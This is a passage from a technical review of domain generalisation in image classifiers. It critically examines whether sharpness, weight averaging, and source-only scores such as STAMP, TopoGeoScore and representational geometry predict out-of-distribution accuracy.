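Bias is the error that remains after averaging over all possible training runs. Variance is how much the predictions differ from run to run, and covariance is the part of this variation that the averaged networks share. If bias² is 0.10, the variance is 0.08 and the covariance is 0.05, a single network has an expected error of 0.18, and averaging 20 networks lowers it to about 0.15. If the networks were more diverse, with a covariance of 0.02, the error of the average would be about 0.12.

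This formula does not include sharpness, and it suggests averaging networks that differ more from one another than successive versions from a single run. Ramé and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the same pretrained network many times, with different learning rates, augmentations and other settings, and averaged the final weights. They report the best results to date on the real-world datasets in DomainBed. Because they derived the method from the formula, these results support their account, but they do not rule out a contribution from flatness.

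The two explanations also have different implications for SAM. If flatness were the cause, a method that optimises it directly should do at least as well as one that reaches it indirectly. Ramé and colleagues point out that weight averaging beats SAM on unseen domains. This doesn't rule out flatness as the cause, because SWAD may be flatter in the sense that affects generalisation. SAM lowers the worst-case rise in loss, whereas Cha and colleagues found SWAD flatter by a measure that uses random directions.

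The results of combining SAM with weight averaging are harder to reconcile with flatness. Ramé and colleagues report that adding SAM helps on unshifted data but not on shifted data, and the survey by Yu and colleagues reports that adding SAM to SWAD lowers its accuracy. If the combination reaches flatter minima than SWAD alone, flatness cannot be the whole explanation.

Weight averaging also fails on ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured digits in which the link between colour and label reverses in the test data. Ramé and colleagues' formula explains the failure, since averaging does not reduce bias and every network learns the same misleading link. The failure does not refute Cha and colleagues' theorem, which excludes shifts that change how labels relate to images.

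Flatness can also be a by-product of a method with a different aim. *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) describes SWAD as reaching flatness passively, since it never optimises a measure of sharpness. In *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation*, Hemati, Beitollahi and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to fill the gaps between training domains, for example by redrawing a cartoon dog in the style of a photograph. With plain training on the enlarged dataset, accuracy on PACS rose from 85.5% to 88.5%. Worst-case sharpness was also lower than without the generated images, although they had not aimed for flatness.

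Hemati and colleagues conclude that the flatter minima explain the better generalisation. Their experiment cannot establish this, because the generated images changed the training data as well as the sharpness. A more varied training set could improve accuracy on new styles and flatten the minimum without either effect causing the other. The evidence from SWAD has a similar problem, because averaging weights reduces both sharpness and variance.

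### Small networks and fine-tuned ones

Nakai and colleagues used plain training, rather than a method for reaching flat minima, with more than 10,000 combinations of settings. They examined which of over 40 measures tracked the generalisation gap. The design follows Jiang and colleagues' study of unshifted data but adds shifted test sets and further measures, including some of calibration.

Most of the networks were small and were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. They used three convolutional designs and varied in settings including the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay. The shifted data were CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P, two sets of artificially altered images. For these networks, many sharpness measures correlated positively with the generalisation gap both with and without a shift, as the flatness hypothesis predicts. The correlation was often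 stronger on the shifted images, and its sign was more consistent than for other families of measures.

The relation was still fairly weak once some training settings were known. For a limited set of cases, Nakai and colleagues repeated Jiang and colleagues' test of how much a measure adds when some settings are already known. These are the percentages of the remaining uncertainty about which network has the larger gap that each measure removed:

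| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 3.2% | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Rise in loss after one step uphill | 0.8% | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Largest rise per unit of radius | 0.1% | 4.6% | 7.4% |
| Random noise scaled by weight size | 0.2% | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Average of all 12 sharpness measures | 0.9% | 1.6% | 3.1% |

The averages are consistent with the claim that sharpness becomes more informative under a shift, but the Hessian eigenvalue became slightly less informative on CIFAR-10-C. On the unshifted images, the average training loss removed 6.4%, more than any sharpness measure. Unlike Jiang and colleagues, Nakai and colleagues did not train all networks to the same loss, so part of the gap reflects how well each network fitted its training data.

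The PACS and VLCS experiments used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with a new final layer, and trained it for 5,000 steps. They left out each domain in turn and varied only the learning rate (four values) and weight decay (three values). That gives 12 networks per unseen domain and 48 per dataset, so these results come from only 96 of the 10,000 networks.

The table shows Kendall's tau between each measure and the gap, averaged over the four choices of unseen domain. A negative value means sharper networks had smaller gaps.

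| Measure | PACS, training domains | PACS, unseen domain | VLCS, training domains | VLCS, unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | −0.55 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| Hessian trace | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.37 | −0.31 |
| Average squared gradient | −0.64 | −0.20 | −0.39 | −0.30 |
| Random noise scaled by weight size | −0.51 | −0.23 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Rise in loss after one step uphill | −0.31 | −0.12 | −0.27 | −0.11 |
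| Largest rise per unit of radius | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

If a measure were unrelated to the gap, an average over four groups of 12 networks would have a standard deviation of about 0.11. The values around −0.3 are therefore unlikely to be noise, but those around −0.1 easily could be.

The last measure stayed positive. Nakai and colleagues call it "adaptive sharpness", but it does not scale perturbations by the size of each weight. It is the largest rise in loss relative to the radius, taken over several radii. The row for noise scaled by weight size is closer to the usual meaning of adaptive sharpness, and it is negative throughout. The last two measures use the same kind of uphill step and differ mainly in its length, so the sign seems to depend on how far from the trained weights the loss is measured.

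### What could have reversed the sign?

Nakai and colleagues describe the reversal as a difference between artificial corruptions and natural shifts, and between training from scratch and fine-tuning. The two sets of experiments differ in both respects at once, and also in image size, network design and the range of settings.

The correlations are also negative on held-out images from the training domains, where there is no shift, and on PACS they are clearly stronger there than on the unseen domain. The natural shift therefore cannot have reversed the sign, which leaves pretraining and the other differences as possible explanations.

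The learning rate accounts for most of the negative correlation. Among networks that differed only in learning rate, the average tau between the Hessian trace and the gap on the unseen domain was −0.36 on PACS and −0.44 on VLCS. Among networks that differed only in weight decay, it was 0.00 on both. For the average squared gradient on VLCS, tau was −0.50 when only the learning rate differed and +0.33 when only weight decay differed. Sharpness was therefore of little use for comparing fine-tuned networks with the same learning rate.

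Networks whose weights had moved further from their starting point also had larger gaps on the unseen domain, with a tau of 0.23 on PACS and 0.32 on VLCS, and this relation too came from the learning rate. All of these results fit the explanation that Andriushchenko and colleagues suggested for their fine-tuned CLIP models, that a higher learning rate leads to a flatter minimum but damages useful pretrained features.

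Nakai and colleagues suggest instead that a pretrained network already lies in a broad flat region, and that adapting well to a particular domain may require a sharper, more specialised minimum within it. This is a conjecture, as they did not compare the sharpness of the networks before and after fine-tuning. The explanation also applies poorly to the unseen domain, because the networks had no data from it to adapt to. They recommend measuring flatness relative to the pretrained network to account for the starting point.

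A more mundane possibility is that some networks had not finished learning. A poorly fitted network can have a small gap even if it does badly on shifted data, and can look sharp because its outputs are less confident.

If poor fitting had caused the reversal, networks with a higher training loss should also have had smaller gaps. The tau between the loss and the gap on the unseen domain was 0.03 on PACS and −0.01 on VLCS, which counts against this explanation. The check isn't conclusive, because Nakai and colleagues define the loss as an average over the training set or an evaluation split, and the argument applies only to training loss.

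The PACS and VLCS results do not show that developers should prefer sharper networks, because a smaller gap does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, even among well-fitted networks.

The choice of target could also have affected the CIFAR-10 results. A network that fails to train and gives the same answer for every image has about 10% accuracy on both training and shifted data, so its gap is close to zero. It may also look very flat, because small changes to its weights hardly affect the loss. Enough such failures would produce a positive correlation between sharpness and the gap even if the two were unrelated among successfully trained networks. Nakai and colleagues list holding the training error fixed as future work.

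Two further experiments would separate the effect of pretraining from the effects of the other differences. One would train a ResNet-50 on PACS from scratch, and the other would fine-tune a pretrained network on CIFAR-10 and test it on the corrupted images. If pretraining causes the reversal, the correlation should be positive in the first experiment and negative in the second.

### Predicting the error itself

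In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) avoided the problem with the gap by predicting the error on the unseen domain directly. They used empirical risk minimisation to train about 12,000 networks on PACS, VLCS and RotatedMNIST (handwritten digits rotated by different angles). For each combination of dataset and training domains, they sampled 100 random settings of learning rate, batch size, weight decay and, for the larger networks, dropout.

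They computed Spearman's coefficient across networks for each unseen domain and averaged the results. They also fitted regressions that combined each measure with the error on held-out source data, to test whether the measure improved on predictions from that error alone. One version used a single equation for all datasets and domains, while the other used a separate equation for each domain, which requires labelled shifted data.

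| Measure | Alone | With source error, one equation | With source error, one equation per domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out source data | 0.712 | – | – |
| Sharpness | 0.117 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| Uncertainty of predictions on source data | 0.598 | 0.712 | 0.705 |
| Uncertainty of predictions on shifted data | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.812 |
| Sensitivity of outputs to changes in the input | 0.420 | 0.762 | 0.834 |

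Sharpness was a weak predictor by itself and added almost nothing when combined with the error on source data. Even 0.117 is generous, because Vedantam and colleagues chose the best version within each family of measures. They also reversed the sign of any measure that correlated negatively with the error, so the result does not show whether flat or sharp networks did better.

This evidence is more useful for choosing a model than a correlation with the gap, because the networks differed in ordinary training settings, the target was the error a user would see, and the comparison included ID accuracy. It does not cover choices between different kinds of pretraining or between plain training and methods such as SWAD.

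Vedantam and colleagues also tested a measure, related to curvature, that uses unlabelled shifted inputs. It finds the directions in weight space in which small changes most affect the model's outputs, for source images and for shifted ones, and compares the two sets. A close match should mean that the model handles both kinds of image similarly. The coefficient was 0.441, much higher than for sharpness, although it varied from 0.212 on PACS to 0.585 on RotatedMNIST. Knowing whether the sensitive directions change under a shift therefore seems more useful than knowing how steep they are on source data.

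### Lowering sharpness and comparing it

Cha et al. compared models with and without weight averaging, whereas Nakai et al. and Vedantam et al. compared models trained in the ordinary way with different settings. A method that lowers sharpness can improve every model it is applied to, even if sharpness poorly predicts how the resulting models rank in out-of-distribution generalisation.

Suppose developers train three networks with different learning rates, and that weight averaging makes each one flatter and lowers its error by 3 points:

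| Network | Sharpness, plain | Error, plain | Sharpness, averaged | Error, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 34% | 1 | 31% |
| B | 4 | 30% | 3 | 27% |
| C | 6 | 26% | 5 | 23% |

Averaging lowers the error in all three cases, and the 3 pairs that compare a network with its own averaged version agree with the flatness hypothesis. The other 12 pairs among the six models contradict it, so Kendall's tau between sharpness and error is (3 − 12)/15 = −0.6. A user who picked the flattest model would get an error of 31%, although another model in the pool has an error of 23%. The learning rate affects the error not only through sharpness, and in this pool its other effects are larger than the benefit of averaging.

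Nakai and colleagues found that sharper fine-tuned networks had smaller gaps, but this does not mean that making a network sharper would reduce its gap. For example, the rescaling that Dinh and colleagues described raises sharpness by many measures but leaves the gap unchanged. If the learning rate explains the correlation, lowering the learning rate might reduce the gap, and the rise in sharpness would be a side effect.

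SWAD's gains are good evidence that averaging weights works on these benchmarks, but weaker evidence that flatness is the reason. A direct test would change flatness while keeping the training data, learning rate, training loss and number of averaged networks the same, and would use a measure of flatness that rescaling the weights does not affect. If OOD accuracy still rose as the minimum became flatter, flatness would be a plausible cause. Nakai and colleagues, whose analysis is correlational, call for controlled experiments of this kind.

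## Ranking models from source data alone

A hospital that must choose a classifier before scanning any slides can compare the candidates by ID accuracy and sharpness. Vedantam and colleagues found that sharpness added almost nothing to predictions from the error on source data, so ID accuracy is the baseline for new source-only scores. Three recent papers propose such scores, computed from a model's outputs or internal features. Liu and colleagues prove in their 2026 preprint that if any shift is possible, no source-only rule, including these three, can always pick the best version.

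### Two hospitals with the same source data

The proof uses two hypothetical hospitals, each with a single slide on which two saved versions of a classifier disagree. The slide shows a tumour at the first hospital and no tumour at the second, so no version is best at both, and the rule cannot determine from the source data which hospital it faces. Even if the rule chooses at random, with probability p of picking a version that predicts "tumour", it is right with probability p at the first hospital and 1 − p at the second, so at one of them it is right at most half the time.

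This applies to ID accuracy, sharpness and any other source-only score, but it only rules out a guarantee that holds for every conceivable shift. To get a guarantee, one has to assume something about the shift. Liu and colleagues write the OOD accuracy of a version θ as

OOD accuracy = ψ(ID accuracy) + ε(θ),

where ψ is an increasing function and ε is whatever ID accuracy leaves unexplained. Let ω be the largest difference in ε between any two versions. The version with higher ID accuracy is then certain to be better on the shifted data if the difference in ψ exceeds ω.

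Suppose each point of ID accuracy corresponds to 0.8 points of accuracy on the shifted data, and ω is 3 points. A version with 95% ID accuracy is certain to beat one with 90%, because the expected difference is 4 points, which is more than ω. If the two versions have 92% and 90%, the expected difference is only 1.6 points, so either could do better on the shifted data.

The main assumption is that ω is small, since the equation alone puts no restriction on ε. Checking this assumption requires labelled shifted data. The straight lines that Miller and colleagues found are evidence that it often holds approximately. On the probit scale, the line is ψ and the scatter around it is ε.

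### Testing for information beyond ID accuracy

A new score improves on ID accuracy only if it predicts some of ε. A high correlation with OOD accuracy doesn't show this, because the score may just be another way of measuring ID accuracy. The usual test is a partial correlation, which measures how closely the score and OOD accuracy are related after removing what ID accuracy explains in each. If r_SO is the correlation between score and OOD accuracy, r_IO the one between ID and OOD accuracy, and r_SI the one between score and ID accuracy, then

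partial correlation = (r_SO − r_SI · r_IO) / √((1 − r_SI²)(1 − r_IO²)).

Suppose OOD accuracy has a correlation of 0.85 with a score and 0.86 with ID accuracy. If the score and ID accuracy have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, the partial correlation between the score and OOD accuracy, controlling for ID accuracy, is only 0.21. If their correlation is 0.60, the partial correlation is 0.82. An ordinary results table would show the same 0.85 in both cases, although the score adds much to the prediction from ID accuracy only in the second.

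A positive partial correlation can still arise just from noise in measured ID accuracy. If the source test set is small, a second noisy measure of the same ability will add information by averaging out some of that noise, which a larger source test set would also do.

### Two X-rays of the same patient

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, a preprint, propose a score based on pairs of source images. Some pairs belong together, such as two photographs of the same class or two X-rays of the same patient. The others are random. Let SV be the average squared distance between the model's outputs for the two images of a matched pair, and AV the same average for random pairs. The score is

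STAMP = 1 − SV/AV.

A ResNet-18 had an SV of 0.0050 and an AV of 0.0224, which gives a score of 0.78. A frozen CLIP network with a newly trained final layer had an SV of 0.0024 and an AV of 0.0064, which gives 0.63. CLIP's outputs changed less between two X-rays of the same patient, but they also differed much less between patients, so its score, which depends on the ratio of SV to AV, is lower. Across 40 models tested on Vietnamese X-rays, the combined score had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with OOD performance, compared with −0.19 for low SV alone and 0.64 for high AV alone.

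When the matched pairs are independent images of the same class, STAMP estimates the share of the variance in the outputs that lies between classes. This is because the average squared distance is twice the within-class variance for matched pairs and twice the total variance for random ones. Mahbub and Biswas acknowledge that this derivation does not cover two X-rays of one patient, which are not independent draws from a class.

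They tested 44 X-ray models on four outside collections. Most were networks that they had fully fine-tuned on the source data, a large public collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with labels for 14 conditions. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random image with a condition than to one without it, averaged over conditions. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. The table gives Spearman's coefficient between each score and AUROC on the outside data:

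| Score | VinDr | CheXpert | MIMIC | RSNA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on source data | 0.861 | 0.869 | 0.887 | 0.291 | 0.727 |
| STAMP | 0.855 | 0.851 | 0.844 | 0.311 | 0.715 |
| STAMP with rotated copies (31 models) | 0.860 | 0.758 | 0.790 | 0.430 | 0.709 |
| ATC | 0.448 | 0.442 | 0.402 | 0.229 | 0.380 |
| Agreement between models | 0.234 | 0.413 | 0.357 | 0.274 | 0.320 |

Plain source AUROC, which is also a source-only score, has a slightly higher average than STAMP, although the preprint's abstract claims the best average source-only ranking for STAMP. The preprint lists source AUROC separately because it needs labels. On the probit scale, Pearson's correlation with VinDr performance was 0.752 for STAMP and 0.796 for source AUROC. Source AUROC also correlated more strongly with performance on CheXpert (0.785 against 0.708) and MIMIC (0.832 against 0.760). None of these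 differences was statistically significant, but with 44 models that is weak evidence that the two scores are equally good.

STAMP has a large lead over ATC and agreement, which use the shifted images, but the comparison puts those two methods at a disadvantage. Both estimate accuracy for classifiers that pick one class per image, while here each image can have several conditions and the target is AUROC.

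RSNA has only pneumonia labels, which explains why scores averaged over 14 conditions are low there. STAMP reached 0.663 when it used only the pneumonia output. Mahbub and Biswas report that STAMP substantially outperforms source AUROC on RSNA, but they compare this pneumonia-only version with an AUROC averaged over all 14 conditions. The fair baseline would be source AUROC for pneumonia alone, which a hospital could compute just as easily.

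### What the X-ray score adds

STAMP seems to contain some information that source AUROC lacks. On VinDr, its partial correlation after controlling for source AUROC was 0.545, and also controlling for model size barely changed it. Given this value, the formula above implies a correlation of about 0.80 between the two scores, so they overlap a lot. Even so, a hospital would probably rank these models better using both scores than using either alone.

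The size of this benefit is uncertain. Mahbub and Biswas also test whether STAMP predicts which models lie above or below the line relating source AUROC to outside AUROC. For VinDr, the main text gives a correlation of 0.411, but an appendix gives 0.702.

The mix of models could also explain part of STAMP's partial correlation. STAMP almost completely separates the 31 fully fine-tuned networks (0.754 to 0.805) from eight frozen networks with a new final layer (0.626 to 0.754). If frozen networks do worse on outside data than their source AUROC suggests, any score that identifies them will have a positive partial correlation. STAMP still had a coefficient of 0.820 within the 31 fine-tuned networks, so it does more than separate the groups. But that is an ordinary correlation, and the preprint does not report how much STAMP adds to source AUROC within those 31, which is the comparison a developer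 would usually face.

Patient pairs are also unlikely to reveal that a model relies on a chest tube or on features of the scanner. A patient who has a chest tube in one X-ray may well have it in the next, and both X-rays probably come from the same hospital. A model that relies on either would then give steady outputs for each patient and different outputs for different patients, so its score would be high. One fine-tuned network, a ResNet-50 with an added attention mechanism, had the lowest SV of the 31 but ranked 21 places lower on VinDr than STAMP predicted. Mahbub and Biswas attribute this to stability specific to the NIH images.

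The preprint's theory does not help much here. It gives an approximate limit on the error under a shift, whose first term is 4 · (1 − STAMP)/STAMP. For the best X-ray network, which scores 0.805, this term is already 0.97. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the limit rules out almost nothing, even before adding the term for the shift itself.

The X-ray version needs only a record of which images belong to which patient, not diagnoses, so a hospital could compute it on old, unlabelled X-rays. This helps the original developers little, since they needed labelled images to train the model.

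### Twenty-seven ImageNet models

For photographs, Mahbub and Biswas paired images of the same ImageNet class. They first rescaled each model's outputs with a single number, its temperature, fitted on 2,000 labelled images, so that differences in overall confidence would not affect the score. These are Spearman's coefficients for 27 models:

| Shifted data | STAMP | STAMP, controlling for ImageNet accuracy |
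|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet (unusual viewpoints and backgrounds) | 0.984 | 0.949 |
| Dollar Street (homes at different incomes) | 0.940 | 0.804 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.928 | 0.755 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.911 | 0.700 |
| ImageNet-C (artificial corruptions) | 0.905 | 0.662 |

These partial correlations are the strongest evidence in the preprint that a source-only score can improve on ID accuracy. (Another passage gives 0.935 for ObjectNet instead of 0.949, which makes little difference.) But a high partial correlation does not necessarily mean a much better ranking. On Dollar Street, ImageNet accuracy alone had a coefficient of 0.902, and STAMP raised it by only 0.038.

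STAMP and accuracy are related by construction. Suppose a model puts all its probability on one class, is right with probability a, and spreads its errors over many classes. Two images of the same class then get the same prediction with probability about a², while two images of different classes almost never do. STAMP is therefore about a², or 0.64 for a model with 80% accuracy, and ranks such models exactly as ID accuracy does. Any information STAMP adds to accuracy must come from how real models differ from this case, for instance in how they distribute probability among the wrong classes. The preprint does not test which of these differences matters.

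The team excluded models whose fitted temperature was above 3. These were mainly self-supervised networks without a working ImageNet classifier, with accuracies of at most 0.2%. The highest temperature among the remaining models was 1.37 and the lowest among the excluded ones was 5.76, so any cutoff between those values would have excluded the same models. Excluding them is reasonable because nobody would deploy them and they would have made the ranking easier, but it means the ImageNet results mostly concern ordinary supervised classifiers. The X-ray pool, by contrast, included a network that gives the same output for every image.

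Mahbub and Biswas name many source-only baselines, including confidence, calibration error and the stability of predictions under small image changes, but not sharpness. Their results therefore don't show whether STAMP beats sharpness, or whether adding sharpness would improve STAMP.

### Graphs of a model's features

TopoGeoScore uses a network's internal features instead of its outputs. In their 2026 preprint, Hazratian and colleagues take the features from just before the final layer for 100 source images per class. They turn each class into a graph by linking two images if each is among the other's 10 nearest neighbours, then measure three properties of the graph.

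The first is its overall complexity, measured as the sum of the logarithms of the Laplacian's non-zero eigenvalues. The Laplacian is a matrix that describes how the points of a graph are connected. For three points in a chain, the non-zero eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian are 1 and 2, so the sum is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Linking the two ends to make a triangle changes the eigenvalues to 1.5 and 1.5, and the sum rises to 0.81. The redundant link therefore increases the complexity, and the score treats lower complexity as a sign of robustness.

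The second property is local curvature. For two linked images u and v,

curvature = 1 − W(u, v)/d(u, v),

where d is the distance between the images and W is the average distance needed to move the neighbourhood of one onto the neighbourhood of the other. In a tight cluster, the neighbourhoods overlap and the curvature is positive. On a thin bridge between two clusters, they lie further apart than the images themselves, and it is negative. The third property summarises loops and disconnected pieces in the graph.

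TopoGeoScore is a weighted sum of these properties and two terms that measure disagreement between complexity and curvature. A low score should mean a robust model. To set the weights without shifted data, the team requires the score to stay about the same when they rotate the features or add mild noise, and to rise when they shuffle the labels or the features.

The main test ranks 21 versions of one ResNet-18, saved every 10 epochs while it trained on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10.1, the score had a Spearman correlation of −0.945 with OOD accuracy, where −1 would be perfect. Complexity alone reached −0.913 and selected the same version as the score, which was the most accurate one, at 89.75%. The other properties and the learned weights therefore added fairly little on this test.

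On the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, the coefficient was −0.641, or −0.629 for complexity alone. This test pools 21 versions at five levels of severity, for 105 data points. A source-only score is the same at all five levels, so it cannot account for the drop in accuracy as corruption gets worse. The score may therefore rank the versions better within each level than it does across the pooled data.

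The main results compare TopoGeoScore only with its own components and fixed-weight combinations of them, not with ID accuracy or sharpness. The lack of an ID accuracy baseline is a serious problem for this pool. ID accuracy usually rises during training, and when Miller and colleagues tested networks after every epoch, they found a nearly linear relationship between ID accuracy and accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, a test set similar to CIFAR-10.1. ID accuracy might well match or beat TopoGeoScore's correlation of −0.945, with the opposite sign. It would also easily rule out weak versions in the pool, such as the one selected by curvature alone, which has 71.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. Until someone computes a partial correlation, there is no evidence that TopoGeoScore adds information beyond ID accuracy.

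A good rank correlation doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked model is good. In one of the team's checks, removing the requirement that the score stay stable under rotation and noise slightly improved the coefficient on CIFAR-10-C, to −0.645. But the top-ranked version had an accuracy of 70.5%, while the best had 92.5%. A hospital deploys only one model, so it needs to know how good the top choice is as well as how well the score ranks the models overall.

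In the preprint, Hazratian and colleagues also test five image models on ImageNet-C, five language models on HANS, and networks that classify scientific papers. With five models, a random ranking would be exactly right one time in 120. They rightly treat these tests as supporting evidence.

### Features for classes the model has never seen

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) designed their main experiment to find differences between networks that ID accuracy does not show. They trained five families of image networks on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, weight decays, optimisers and random seeds. All the networks had more than 99% training accuracy and between 88% and 95% test accuracy, but networks with similar ID accuracy could differ greatly in OOD performance.

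However, "OOD" here mostly means a new task with different classes, not the same diagnoses at a new hospital. The team froze each network's features, trained a new final layer on a dataset with other classes, such as CIFAR-100, and measured its accuracy there. This tests how useful the features are for the new task, and it requires labelled data from that task.

The best predictors were measures of the shape of each class in feature space. The images of one class form a cloud of points, and its effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the cloud varies. One simple measure of this is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along perpendicular directions. If four directions have variance 4 each, the ratio is 256/64 = 4. If the variances are instead 13, 1, 1 and 1, it is 256/172 ≈ 1.5, because most of the variation lies in one direction.

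Chou and colleagues prefer a version that gives more weight to the points that matter for separating the classes. It comes from a formula for how many random directions are needed to keep P classes separable about half the time:

N = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)),

where D is the effective dimension, R is the spread of the clouds relative to the distance of their centres, and Ψ, the utility, is low if the network has compressed the clouds more than is useful for separating them. With two classes, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N is 11.1 when D is 10 and 5.6 when D is 5.

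A lower dimension makes the original classes easier to separate, but networks with low dimension and low utility did worse on new classes. Chou and colleagues interpret this as overspecialisation, which makes sense because a feature that is useless for telling cats from trucks may be needed for new classes. Dimension and utility predicted performance on new classes across network designs, sizes and optimisers, while ID accuracy was only weakly and inconsistently related to it.

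On corrupted versions of the original images, where the classes stay the same, ID accuracy was the strongest predictor, although it sometimes failed. The geometric pattern found with new classes did not appear here. A hospital that uses the same diagnoses on images from a new scanner faces a shift more like the corruption test than the new-class test, so these results give it little reason to replace ID accuracy with geometry.

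The team then applied the idea to public ImageNet models. They took 20 designs, each available with an older and a newer set of weights, where the newer set had higher ImageNet accuracy. For 14 designs, the published results include a clear geometric prediction of which set would do better on nine new datasets. These predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%, against a reported 37% for ImageNet accuracy. The 37% seems to cover all 20 designs, because the exact figure, 37.22%, corresponds to 67 of 180 comparisons. On the same 126 comparisons, ImageNet accuracy was right in 40, or 32%, based on the published accuracies.

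Both figures make geometry look better than it is. It favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 designs, and always picking the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). Its whole advantage over that rule comes from one design, a wide ResNet. On the two largest transformers, it was right in only 1 of 9 comparisons for one and 4 of 9 for the other. The result shows that higher ImageNet accuracy can go with features that transfer less well, but it is weak evidence that geometry can be used to predict when this will happen.

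### Choosing among versions with nearly equal accuracy

When candidates have almost the same ID accuracy, the expected difference in OOD accuracy is small and ε can easily outweigh it. Liu and colleagues tested this in 540 training runs on PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, with 51 checkpoints from each. Among checkpoints within 0.5 points of the best source accuracy, source accuracy was almost useless for ranking accuracy on the unseen domain, with average Spearman coefficients of −0.05 on OfficeHome, 0.14 on PACS and 0.07 on Terra Incognita.

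Their alternative keeps all versions within the 0.5-point margin and chooses the one with the most reliable probabilities on source data. It combines negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct class), with calibration error, which is the mismatch between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The accuracy margin is necessary because an untrained network can be well calibrated when its confidence and accuracy are both low. When the team chose by calibration error alone on OfficeHome, they got the untrained network in about 95% of runs.

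The team developed the rule on PACS and then evaluated it in 360 runs on the other two datasets. Compared with choosing the model with the highest source accuracy, the rule improved the predicted probabilities on the unseen domain, lowering the negative log-likelihood by 0.030 on average (95% interval 0.012 to 0.048). Accuracy rose by 0.21 points, but the interval ran from −0.06 to +0.50, so the rule may have had no effect on accuracy. It lowered accuracy by at least one point in 14% of all 540 runs. A hospital that cares only about accuracy has little reason to use the rule, but it might still be useful to one that relies on the predicted probabilities, for example to decide which slides a pathologist should check first.

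Another option is to simulate the shift by leaving out one source domain in extra training runs and choosing the training step that works best on it. In a smaller experiment with two training methods and two datasets, this also gave better probabilities, but accuracy was slightly lower in all four combinations than when choosing by ordinary source accuracy. Averaging the weights of several saved versions worked better than choosing one. In a separate set of 180 OfficeHome runs, averaging reached 62.6% accuracy on the unseen domain, compared with 60.9% for choosing by highest source accuracy and 61.0% for the reliability rule. Averaging required recomputing the networks' normalisation statistics on source images, and without that step accuracy fell to 48.4%.
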